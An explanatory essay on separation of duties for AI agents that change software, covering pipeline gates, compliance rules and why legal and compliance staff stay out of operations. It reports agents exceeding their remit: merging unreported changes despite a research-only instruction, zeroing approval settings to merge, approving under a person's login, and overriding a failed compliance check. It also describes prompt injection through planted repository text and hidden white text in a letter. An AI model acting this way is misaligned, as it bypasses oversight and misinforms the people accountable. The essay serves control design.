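# Separation of duties for AI agents in software deployment, and why compliance and legal functions are kept out of operations

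## What separation of duties means when AI agents change software

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no party can complete it alone. Accounting departments have long had one clerk prepare a payment voucher and someone else issue the cheque. Software organisations apply the same idea to their live systems by requiring whoever writes a change to get someone else's agreement before it affects customers.

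AI agents now work on both sides of that arrangement. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools, for example by editing code or starting a deployment. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, describe public projects on the code-hosting platform GitHub where one agent writes a change and another reviews it. They call this closed-loop AI review, but caution that people may also have reviewed the changes without appearing in the data. Some organisations also let agents release changes or check them against legal and compliance rules. A sensitive change that once required several people to cooperate may now require only one person with several agents.

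### How a change reaches production

A developer or an agent edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared code. The deployment pipeline is the series of automated steps that take the change from there to production, the live system. The pipeline has gates, which are points that a change cannot pass until a stated condition is met. Gates commonly require both a passing run of the automated tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. Once both conditions are met, someone merges the change, and a release puts the shared code into production. The release can also have a gate. GitHub's *3 ways to meet compliance needs without slowing down agility* describes a setting that makes the deployment job wait for manual approval.

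*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) follows a typical change through such a pipeline at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. An engineer's account opened a pull request of 922 changed lines, with markers showing that an agent had worked on them, and the required tests passed. A script then updated the branch with the shared code, which produced a new revision. An engineer's account approved that revision, the tests passed on it, and the technical lead's account merged it less than a minute later. The approval has to name the exact revision because otherwise an author could get one version approved and merge another.

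A hypothetical payments firm wants to shorten how long it keeps customer records, from seven years to five. The code stores this period as one number, which a nightly job reads before deleting all older records. Dana, a developer, directs a coding agent and a review agent. Omar is an engineer on another team. Priya, the release manager, directs the deployment agent. Lee, the compliance officer, directs a compliance agent and belongs to the compliance function, the staff and agents that check whether the firm follows the rules that apply to it. Ruth, a lawyer, directs a legal agent and belongs to the legal function, which advises on the firm's legal position. Lee and Ruth both have reason to care about the number, since a firm can get into trouble for keeping records too long or destroying them too early.

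Seven duties cover what these people and agents might do to the change.

| Duty | What the party does | In the retention change |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes the change and opens the pull request | Replaces seven years with five |
| Review | Examines the change and reports findings | Looks for other jobs that read the same number |
| Approve | Gives the decision that a gate counts | Accepts this exact revision for merging |
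| Deploy | Puts the change into the live system | Starts the release to production |
| Hold | Orders that the change stay out of production, and gains no power to deploy anything | Stops the release while a lawyer checks a court case |
| Override | Lets a change pass despite a failed gate or a hold, and records that decision | Releases the change although a compliance check failed |
| Inspect records | Reads the audit trail, the protected record of who asked for, approved and carried out each action, and with what effect | Finds out afterwards who accepted the new number |

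Merging has no separate row because it should require no new decision once the approval and the tests are in place. If merging releases the code immediately, whoever merges also deploys.

People often review and approve a change in one sitting, which makes the two duties easy to confuse. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) separates them. Every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment does not count toward the merge requirements. Administrators can turn on a setting, off by default, that has Copilot submit an approval that does count. Copilot's findings could be identical with the setting on or off.

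Manji reports that an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes although the precondition had not been met. To enforce the precondition, the engineer needed to place a hold on the changes, or at least withhold approval until it was met.

An organisation can assign the override duty without noticing, because anyone who can edit a gate's settings can let a change through. On 29 September 2026 a script at the same startup set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. All the changes to the protection settings that Manji found in the saved transcripts came from agent sessions. A firm that lists its overrides but not its settings changes will miss merges like the one on 29 September.

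None of the seven duties determines who is responsible for the code after it is merged. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), a study of 29,585 pull request histories across five AI coding tools, distinguishes endorsement from accountability. Endorsement is the clear acceptance of a particular change, while accountability is responsibility for code once it is part of the shared codebase. A team can be accountable for code that no person clearly approved, for instance when the repository's rules merge it automatically.

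### Limiting access and limiting completion

Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Separation of duties, by contrast, limits what one party can complete alone.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another, separation of privilege, is closely related to separation of duties. It holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited this point to the computer scientist Roger Needham and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct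 command. When the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, divides duties among people rather than programs to prevent fraud and error in business data. It splits a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can perform all four can pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrive. If a different person performs each step, the records should match the goods received unless those people conspire. Clark and Wilson also applied the idea to software. Under their rule, a person who may create or certify a program that changes the books may not run it on live data.

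The separation applies to each transaction, so people can switch roles from one to the next. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Likewise, Omar can approve Dana's change on Monday and propose his own on Tuesday.

Least privilege and separation of duties cannot replace each other. Suppose that Dana's coding agent can access only one repository, for one hour. If that access includes the power to approve and release, the agent can still put the retention change into production by itself. Now suppose that Omar must approve the change and Priya must release it, but the agent can read the whole customer database. The agent cannot complete the change alone, but it can still leak the data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the data, systems, actions and destinations open to an agent its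 reachable surface, which least privilege reduces. It calls the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision its maximum completed effect, which separation of duties limits.

### What agents change

Manji does not think agents created any new kind of control failure at Bashi AI. Shared credentials, rules that exist only on paper and scripts that misread test results all predate coding agents. In his account, agents triggered these weaknesses much more often, and under people's names.

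The names matter because access systems work with accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. They allowed for several individuals using one principal, but with agents it is common for one individual to control several principals. Dana could have her coding agent open the retention change from one account and her review agent approve it from another. The platform would record two accounts, although no second person had agreed to the change. An agent and its controlling person, the human who can direct or reconfigure it, therefore count as one party. The payments firm's five people and five agents make up five parties.

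An older GitHub compliance guide favoured a reading of separation of duties that refers to functions and accounts and avoids the word "person". That reading suits an automated pipeline, but it offers little protection when one person can run both the account that writes a change and the account that approves it. GitHub's rule for its own coding agent is stricter. Under *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who has Copilot write a pull request cannot supply a required approval for it, so another reviewer must approve it.

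Bashi AI had no such rule for the agents that Manji, its technical lead, ran through his own GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main branch, excluding automated dependency updates. Every change had passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji says he made the decision himself in some of these cases and left it to the session in others, but he kept no record of which. These figures cover two weeks at a startup with three engineers, so they don't show how common this is elsewhere. However, an agent can approve changes in a person's name wherever it has that person's login.

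Agents can also be misled by planted instructions that a human colleague would usually ignore. A language model receives both its instructions and the files it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence in a file as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. OpenAI regards further instructions to the agent as a weak defence. It relies on repository policies that block the unsafe changes, and on letting the agent propose a fix but not merge it. A second agent may not add much protection against this attack. Dana's coding agent and review agent read the same repository, so a planted sentence that misleads the coding agent could well mislead the review agent too.

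An agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. On 19 August 2026, a Bashi AI agent explicitly instructed to research, report and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for another. The team discovered these actions through a routine query because the agent had not mentioned them in its report.

Agents can also merge changes faster than people can review them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers complain many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic was launching a review product and had an interest in describing the problem, but the complaint is easy to believe. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in between merges. For six of them, the required tests on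 the merged revision started only 8 to 11 minutes afterwards. All six passed, and the merges broke no rule because they went into working branches that the gate did not cover.

A person who reviews an agent's code carefully may still approve its other actions without much scrutiny. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the developers reported their own habits and were not a representative sample. This matters because an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code. Omar could read every line of the retention change and not learn that the agent had copied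 customer records while writing it.

### One agent with every duty

Suppose the payments firm gives a single agent all seven duties and asks it to cut the retention period to five years. The agent finds the number, changes it and opens a pull request. It overlooks a second nightly job, which uses the same number to clear out the evidence files for disputed payments. It also can't learn from the code that Ruth has promised to preserve one merchant's records for a court case, because that promise is in her correspondence.

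The agent now reviews its own work and approves it. It wrote the tests from the same misreading of the code that caused the mistake, so the tests pass. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff (the display of changed lines). Omar might have done that here if he had known about the disputes job, but nobody has asked him.

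A compliance check then fails because the evidence files have a longer minimum period. Lee would have asked why. The agent's task is to ship the change, and it also holds the override duty, so it marks the failure as a false alarm, enters a plausible reason and continues. Ruth would have ordered a hold, but only the agent can place one, and it has just approved the change. The agent deploys the change in the early evening, and both jobs run at midnight.

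The next morning Dana can restore the old number with one more pull request, but the firm can recover only the records that its backups still contain. The audit trail looks orderly, with a proposal, a review, an approval, an override with a reason and a successful deployment. The agent is also responsible for inspecting that trail, and it could truthfully report that no entry is missing.

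## What laws, standards and auditors require

The agent that held all seven duties at the payments firm would break some rules on software changes and comply with others. Most of these rules require an organisation to authorise and test a change before release, but few require a second human to approve it. Some auditors expect this anyway, so a firm needs to know which of its obligations come from the text of a rule and which from custom.

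### Rules that let the organisation choose the division

US federal agencies must apply *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), usually called SP 800-53. Many contractors' contracts require the same controls. An agency starts from a low, moderate or high baseline set of controls, depending on how much harm a failure could do.

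AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, is in the moderate and high baselines. As reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set access rights to match. NIST does not specify which duties these are, so an agency could separate proposing a change from approving it, let one person both approve and deploy it, and still comply with the wording.

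NIST's explanatory discussion, included in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, advises dividing functions among "different individuals or roles" and keeping staff who administer access controls from also administering audit functions. At the payments firm, whoever can edit a gate's settings should therefore not also manage the audit trail. The longer extract of the discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an agent's permissions on the code platform and in the cloud account might each be harmless alone but together let it complete a release.

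AC-5's discussion mentions roles as well as individuals, so an agency could argue that an AI reviewer fills one of the roles. The argument fails if Dana controls both the coding agent and the review agent, because NIST wants to reduce the risk of malicious activity without collusion, and Dana could act alone. The argument is more plausible if only Omar's team can configure the review agent, although AC-5's wording doesn't settle the question.

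AC-6, on least privilege, is easier to apply to agents. It limits users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so nobody has to decide whether it counts as an individual. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, took a similar position at an event in October 2026: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026).

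CM-5, which applies in all three baselines, requires organisations to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change a system. According to the discussion in STIGViewer's copy, they should give only "qualified and authorized individuals" access to initiate changes. Read literally, that excludes an agent that starts a change on its own, though probably not one that carries out a task a qualified engineer gave it.

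An optional addition to CM-5, called dual authorisation, does require two humans. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement any change to the selected components, and both are accountable for it. An AI reviewer could not be one of the two. However, the organisation selects the components, and Open Security Architecture, which lists the baseline for each addition, lists none for this one. An agency can therefore meet even the high baseline without two-person control over its releases.

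SOC 2 is looser still. It is a report that a technology company commissions from an accounting firm to show customers that its controls work. No law requires it, but large customers often do. The accountants use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and criterion CC8.1 covers changes. Cloudaware's *CC8.1* gives its wording, which says that "the entity" authorises, designs, develops, tests, approves and implements changes to meet its objectives. The entity is the whole company, so one employee could do all of this without contradicting the criterion.

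The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which are considerations for applying each criterion. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* reproduces one for CC8.1, which describes a process for approving changes before implementation but does not mention a second person. Separation of duties appears in a different criterion, CC6.3, which Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* summarises as managing access by role.

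Auditors disagree about how much weight the points of focus carry. The AICPA revised them in 2022, and the audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, describes the revisions as new requirements that companies ensure nobody can approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, treats the revised points as considerations and notes that the criteria themselves have not changed since 2017. That is closer to the AICPA's own position, since its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) calls for judgement and does not make companies address every point. But a company whose auditor agrees with Wolf & Company will have to separate the duties or explain what it does instead.

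An AI reviewer could satisfy CC8.1 as written if the company made it part of an approval process and could show that the process worked. Under Wolf & Company's stricter reading, Dana's review agent could not approve her coding agent's change, because both agents belong to the same party. The coding agent's tests would not be enough either, because it would be testing its own work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies with securities listed in the United States. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's reports and its controls. Section 404 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also report on it. Neither section specifies who must approve a software change, but a company's accounts depend on its software. If a developer could alter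 the revenue calculation unnoticed, the officers would have little basis for their certification. Auditors therefore test IT general controls, which include controls over who can change the relevant systems.

For the retention change, the Act would matter only if the payments firm were listed and the deleted records supported its accounts. Even then, a second approver would be only one way to control the risk. Under AS 2201, the US auditing standard for these engagements, a small company with too few staff to segregate duties may use other controls.

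Practical guides often present the Act as stricter than this. *Control 2.8* (2026), a community guide for financial firms that build agents on Microsoft's platform, states that sections 302 and 404 require segregation of duties. It requires four different parties to create, review, approve and deploy each enterprise agent. For agents that a team shares, only the creator and the approver must differ. The four-way split comes from the guide, not the Act, though it may be a good design for a bank.

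An AI reviewer could form part of a company's controls under the Act if management and the auditor had grounds to rely on it. Those grounds might be hard to establish. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (2026), Acciarri and Sullivan of the professional services firm PwC describe an unnamed technology company whose sales, accounting, procurement and payroll agents each had properly approved permissions. Together the agents booked revenue before the related costs were visible and raised commissions on the same deals. In 87 cases the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal. The separation checks flagged nothing for nine months because each covered only one system.

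The story illustrates NIST's warning about violations that span systems, though it involves business transactions rather than code releases, and PwC sells advice on this problem. Acciarri and Sullivan suggest that companies ask whether the software coordinating their agents falls within both their IT general controls and their Sarbanes-Oxley assessment. They do not claim that auditors already require this.

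### Rules that fix part of the division

EU financial firms have less freedom under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial entities. Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which supplies the technical detail, requires a firm to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. In terms of the seven duties, approving must be independent of proposing and deploying, but the same function may propose and deploy.

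This is stricter than a common pipeline setting, which checks only that the approval comes from an account other than the author's. If Dana's teammate approves her change, the check passes and a second person has approved it, but both of them may belong to the function that requested the change. Omar, who works on another team, is a safer choice, provided that his team has no part in requesting or implementing the change.

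Article 17 also covers changes to "security parameters", which probably include a gate's settings. A bank that briefly lowered its required approvals to zero, as the script at Bashi AI did, would have needed independent approval twice, once to lower the number and once to restore it. Firms may use a special procedure for emergency changes but must document, assess and approve those changes afterwards.

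Article 17 does not explicitly require a human approver. Article 16 requires source code reviews that cover static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Firms already use automated tools for both, and an AI reviewer could help. To approve changes under Article 17, the AI reviewer would have to be independent of the functions that request and implement them, which rules out an agent that Dana's team can reconfigure. If Omar's function controlled the agent, the firm could argue that it met this requirement, but the firm's supervisor might not accept that argument.

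Two further articles limit how a bank could give an agent approval rights. Article 20 requires a unique identity and account for each staff member. Article 21 requires firms to restrict shared accounts as far as possible, ensure that users can always be identified for their actions, and avoid combinations of access rights that would let someone get around controls. If agents approved changes through an engineer's login, a bank would struggle to show who had acted. Some smaller firms follow a simplified regime, in which Article 38 requires them to set up a procedure to record and test all changes to their systems (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*).

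Businesses that handle payment card data agree, through contracts with banks and card companies, to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). It would almost certainly bind the payments firm. Under Requirement 6.2.3, businesses must review their custom software for vulnerabilities, manually, automatically or both ways, before releasing it.

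If code is reviewed manually, requirement 6.2.3.1 also requires that someone other than the author review it and that management review and approve it before release. A person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. For example, Dana could write the retention change, Omar could review it and Priya could approve it.

These conditions apply only "if manual code reviews are performed", so a business that relies on human reviewers has more duties to separate than one that relies on an automated scanner. The Council presumably had conventional scanning tools in mind, but under its wording an AI reviewer can also satisfy 6.2.3 as an automated process. The change would still need documented approval by "authorized parties" under requirement 6.5.1. The accompanying guidance describes them as individuals with the authority and knowledge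 to understand the change's impact.

Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles in production from roles in pre-production, the environments where staff build and test software, so that staff deploy only reviewed and approved changes. The Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something. Businesses with few staff may use additional procedural controls instead. The Council gives the example of one person who has an administrator account for development and a separate account with only ordinary user access to production.

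That concession works by limiting what each account can do, without adding a second party. If the same person could direct a deployment agent with full production rights, restricting their own account would achieve little. A small business that relies on the concession should therefore check what each person's agents can access, as well as what the person can access directly.

PCI assessors check practice as well as written policy. For requirement 6.5.1, an assessor picks recent changes to the live system and traces each one back to its documentation, including the approval. For 6.5.4, the assessor observes the process and interviews staff. The single agent's orderly audit trail might pass a quick review of the documents, but it would be much less likely to pass if nobody interviewed could say who had approved the change.

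### What standard setters have said about agents

PCI DSS contains no rules specific to agents, a gap that jPOS, a payments software project, has criticised. jPOS also notes that the PCI Security Standards Council's first AI guidance dealt only with the people who assess compliance. The Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) treats AI as a tool that can analyse data and review documents but cannot be the assessor. A human remains responsible for the assessment.

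The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* addresses agents in payment systems more directly. It says that AI systems cannot accept responsibility, so they should not perform acts that require someone to accept it formally, such as management-level approval. On this view, an approval from Copilot could satisfy the payments firm's gate without counting as the management approval in requirement 6.2.3.1.

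The Council also advises against fully automating the pipeline from writing code to deploying it. Agents may create, test and deploy software as separate steps, provided a human stays involved and responsible. They may also inform an approval decision and act once someone has made it.

A human need not approve every release. Using software patches as its example, the Council accepts anything from a blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. Priya could authorise her deployment agent in advance to install routine patches and still decide on the retention change herself. The Council would sometimes let an agent take defensive actions, such as isolating a system during an attack, without prior approval. All of this is guidance, so a business could depart from it and still comply with PCI DSS, though an assessor may well ask why it did.

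NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations might identify and authorise agents. Neither document binds agencies or settles whether an AI agent may approve a change.

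Federal officials also disagree. At the October 2026 event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, with the tools reporting back to staff. Both men spoke for agencies that apply the same NIST catalogue, which allows either approach on most systems.

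### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act calls these organisations "deployers", even if they never release any software.

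These duties concern the supervision of an AI system and do not require a human to approve each software change. In one setting, remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It moved the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

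Most deployment agents may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, because Annex III does not list writing, reviewing or releasing software. An agent could still be high-risk if it qualifies as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, or if a firm uses its review agent to evaluate engineers' performance. An ordinary coding agent might also change software that is high-risk, such as a lender's credit-scoring model. The lender would then have to maintain human oversight of the model, even though the agent is not high-risk.

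### The rules compared

The table covers the wording of each rule, and notes where auditors or guidance commonly go further.

| Rule | Duties separated | Human required? | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5, AC-6 and CM-5 | Whichever duties the organisation lists | Two humans only under optional dual authorisation; CM-5's discussion refers to individuals who initiate changes | List of separated duties, matching access rights, approved restrictions on changes |
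| SOC 2 CC8.1 | None in the wording; some auditors expect a separate approver and tester | Not specified | A working approval process, with approvals that predate the changes |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3, 6.5.1 and 6.5.4 | Production from pre-production roles; for manual review, author from reviewer and management | Yes for manual review; guidance also expects a human for management-level approval | Written procedures, recent changes traceable to their approvals, staff interviews |
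| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, Article 17 | Approving from requesting and implementing | Not specified, but the approving function must be independent | Description of roles, security checks, change records, later approval of emergency changes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 404 | None in the wording; auditors test controls over system changes | Officers certify the reports, but the Act sets no approver for each change | Management's yearly assessment and the results of control tests |
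| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None for software changes | Yes, to oversee high-risk systems | Overseers with suitable training and authority, and a means of stopping the system |

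## Why compliance and legal functions are kept out of operations

Lee knows about the minimum period for dispute evidence, and Ruth knows about her promise to the merchant, but the engineers know about neither. Lee and Ruth therefore need a way to stop the retention change. Compliance and legal roles, whether people or agents fill them, may read a change, comment on it, demand evidence about it and place a hold. They may not write the change, deploy it or otherwise alter the live system, even if letting them correct and release it seems quicker.

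Lee could demand evidence by asking Dana for a list of every job that reads the retention number. If she doesn't supply one, he can hold the change, but he can't correct the disputes job's code himself.

### Checking one's own work

People are poor judges of their own decisions. If Lee set the retention period and then checked whether the firm keeps its records long enough, any misreading of the law that made him choose the wrong period would probably also make him approve it. If he did notice the mistake, he would have a reason not to report it. The same applies if his compliance agent writes the change, because he and the agent count as one party.

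Article 22 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires investment firms to have a permanent and independent compliance function, which monitors the firm's controls, advises staff and reports to the management body. Article 22(3)(d) bars its members from "the performance of services or activities they monitor". Article 22(4) exempts firms for which this ban would be disproportionate.

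The regulation supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, so it would bind the payments firm only if the firm offered such services. Article 22 doesn't mention software releases, but a brokerage's compliance officer who released new order-handling code could hardly deny taking part in handling orders.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidance on how firms and national supervisors should apply the article. Its *Guidelines on MiFID II compliance function requirements* soften the article slightly, saying compliance staff should "generally" stay out of the activities they monitor. A firm may combine compliance with another control unit, such as anti-money laundering, if this creates no conflict of interest. That offers little support for combining compliance with software delivery, which is not a control unit. Huertas, in *Revisiting ESMA’s 2020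 Guidelines on the MiFID II compliance function*, points out that national supervisors can also add their own expectations.

ESMA also says that other business units should not be able to instruct compliance staff or otherwise influence their work. For a compliance agent, this independence has to cover its configuration. If Dana's team could edit the agent's standing instructions, engineers could influence the compliance function without speaking to Lee.

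The collapse of the British bank Barings in February 1995 shows how much damage one person can do when he controls the check on his own work. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore, so the staff who confirmed and recorded his trades worked for him. He hid losses until they reached about £827 million and ruined the bank. According to the Board of Banking Supervision's July 1995 report, the bank's internal auditors had warned in the summer of 1994 about his double role, but management had not separated the two jobs.

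Leeson was a trader who controlled the checking, whereas Article 22(3)(d) concerns checkers who take part in the business. In both cases, one person can make a mistake and then certify that there is none. The Barings case also supports the hold. The auditors made a recommendation, which management could file without acting on it. If the auditors had been able to stop new trades until someone else ran settlement, management would have found the warning much harder to ignore.

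The self-review argument does not justify complete separation, because compliance staff already review some of their own work. ESMA expects them to help write the firm's policies, and Article 22 then requires them to assess whether those policies are adequate and to "advise and assist" the people they monitor. EU law evidently allows compliance staff some self-review for the sake of good advice, but does not allow them to carry out the activities they monitor.

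### Answering for the decision

A compliance officer who makes operating decisions may become accountable for them. If Lee decided which changes went live and one of them destroyed evidence, a regulator might reasonably ask him why he released it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *Regulatory Notice 22-10*, published in March 2022, describes the chief compliance officer's role as advisory, with business management responsible for supervision. FINRA will charge a compliance officer with failing to supervise only if the firm gave that officer supervisory responsibility and the officer did not carry it out reasonably.

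A firm can give someone that responsibility without intending to. Its written procedures may assign it, but a senior manager can also assign it by implication or by asking the compliance officer to step in when needed. At the payments firm, this might happen if a director asks Lee to look after the releases one evening while Priya is away.

The danger to an individual compliance officer appears to be small. From 2018 to 2021, FINRA brought nearly 440 enforcement actions involving supervisory failures and charged chief compliance officers in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28, the officer was also the firm's chief executive or president. These counts of charges don't measure how risky it is for a compliance officer to take on operating duties, and because they concern the supervision of brokers, they apply to software releases only by analogy.

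A more serious difficulty is that the power to stop a release might also create liability. *Frequently Asked Questions about Liability of Compliance and Legal Personnel at Broker-Dealers* (2013) gives the views of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and is not binding. It lists questions that help decide whether a compliance officer or lawyer counts as a supervisor. One is whether the person had the authority and responsibility to prevent a violation from continuing, even without the power to fire or demote anyone. A hold gives Lee roughly this kind of authority.

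The liability argument therefore distinguishes deployment from advice more clearly than it distinguishes deployment from a hold. Lee would not automatically become a supervisor, since SEC staff look at all the circumstances. They also advise firms to define compliance duties clearly and to make business staff responsible for supervision. The payments firm could state in its procedures that Priya is responsible for everything that goes live, whether or not Lee places a hold. That would help Lee, although he would still have to explain why he did not place a hold if he saw a serious problem.

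### Legal privilege

Legal privilege allows a client to keep certain communications with a lawyer confidential, even from a court. If a company's lawyer also ran releases, a court might decide that some of her messages were ordinary business and order the company to disclose them.

A leading US decision makes this less likely than it sounds. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit considered an internal investigation by KBR, a military contractor. The trial court had refused privilege because KBR had investigated to comply with regulations and company policy rather than to obtain legal advice. *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again*, by the US law firm Cadwalader, explains that the appeals court rejected this reasoning and held that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the communication. According to *D.C. Circuit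 Clarifies Application of Attorney-Client Privilege to Internal Investigations*, by the law firm Hunton, this holds even when a statute requires the compliance programme under which the company investigates.

Under that test, Ruth's advice would not lose its protection just because it also served a business purpose. If she tells Priya to keep the change out of production because of the court case, legal advice is clearly a significant purpose of the message. It is hard to see any legal purpose in a message moving a release to Tuesday. Keeping her out of operations mainly spares the firm from arguing about messages whose purpose is less clear.

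Courts elsewhere may apply other tests, and the KBR case did not involve AI agents. Privilege helps support the rule, but it would be a weak reason on its own.

Every engineer and agent on the project can read the comments on a pull request, so Ruth should not explain her legal reasoning when she places a hold there. The hold can name the change, the records it affects and a person to contact, and she can keep her reasoning in the legal function's own files.

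### Access that the work does not require

Compliance staff need a lot of access, nearly all of it to information. Article 22 entitles the function to all information relevant to its work. ESMA takes this to include databases, recorded telephone calls and electronic messages, and says the compliance officer should also be able to use all relevant information systems and see audit reports. The function uses this access to monitor, advise and report, which Lee can do without the power to change the live system. If he wants to know what the nightly job would delete, he can ask an engineer to run it on a copy of the data.

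Under the principle of least privilege, the compliance function should then have no operating access unless one of its tasks requires it. The most plausible such task is responding to an emergency. Suppose Lee discovers at 11 p.m. that a job in production will delete dispute evidence at midnight. A hold on new changes would not stop the job, because its code is already live. He needs someone who can stop it within the hour, and if nobody is on call, the firm will lose the evidence.

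The rule does have a drawback in that case, but the firm can avoid most of it by keeping an operator on call whom Lee and Ruth can reach at any hour. That is safer than giving compliance and legal permanent access to production to handle one emergency a year.

### Instructions hidden in outsiders' text

Another reason applies particularly to agents. Lee's compliance agent reads customers' complaints, and Ruth's legal agent reads contracts and letters from opposing lawyers. Outsiders write all of this text, and some of them have an interest in what the firm does with its records.

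Suppose the merchant's business partner is the opposing party in the court case and wants the firm's records deleted. He sends Ruth a letter with a line of white text at the bottom, telling any AI system that reads it that the case has been settled and the shorter retention period must go live tonight. Ruth can't see the line, but her agent receives it with the rest of the letter and may act on it.

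OpenAI recommends that firms treat the documents an agent retrieves as untrusted and prevent them from authorising consequential actions on their own. A firm should trace the path from the untrusted text to the action an attacker wants, and find an independent boundary that limits the effect. If Ruth's agent could deploy, the path would run from the letter through the agent straight into production. If it can only comment and place holds, the attacker also has to get past Omar's approval and Priya's release.

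An agent may also exceed its task without being prompted by hostile text, as one did at Bashi AI. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The supplier and price may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a contract. A compliance agent told to keep the firm within its retention rules could similarly conclude that correcting the number was part of its job.

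Even without deployment access, Ruth's agent could still be affected by the hidden line. It could place a needless hold, which would waste some time, or, worse, leave out a hold that the firm needed. Priya should therefore never treat silence from the legal agent as clearance from the legal function.

The line could also reach Dana's coding agent, which may follow the instruction if Ruth's agent quotes the letter in a comment on the pull request. OpenAI warns that harmful text can also persist in an agent's memory and influence later tasks. One precaution is to have the legal agent fill in a short form with fixed fields instead of quoting documents. Another is to restrict where it can send messages, since it reads confidential files and a successful attacker might prefer leaking them to triggering a release.

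OpenAI offers this as practical advice and does not measure how often such attacks succeed against compliance or legal agents. But these agents gain almost nothing from deployment access, so even a small risk outweighs the benefit.

### Objections

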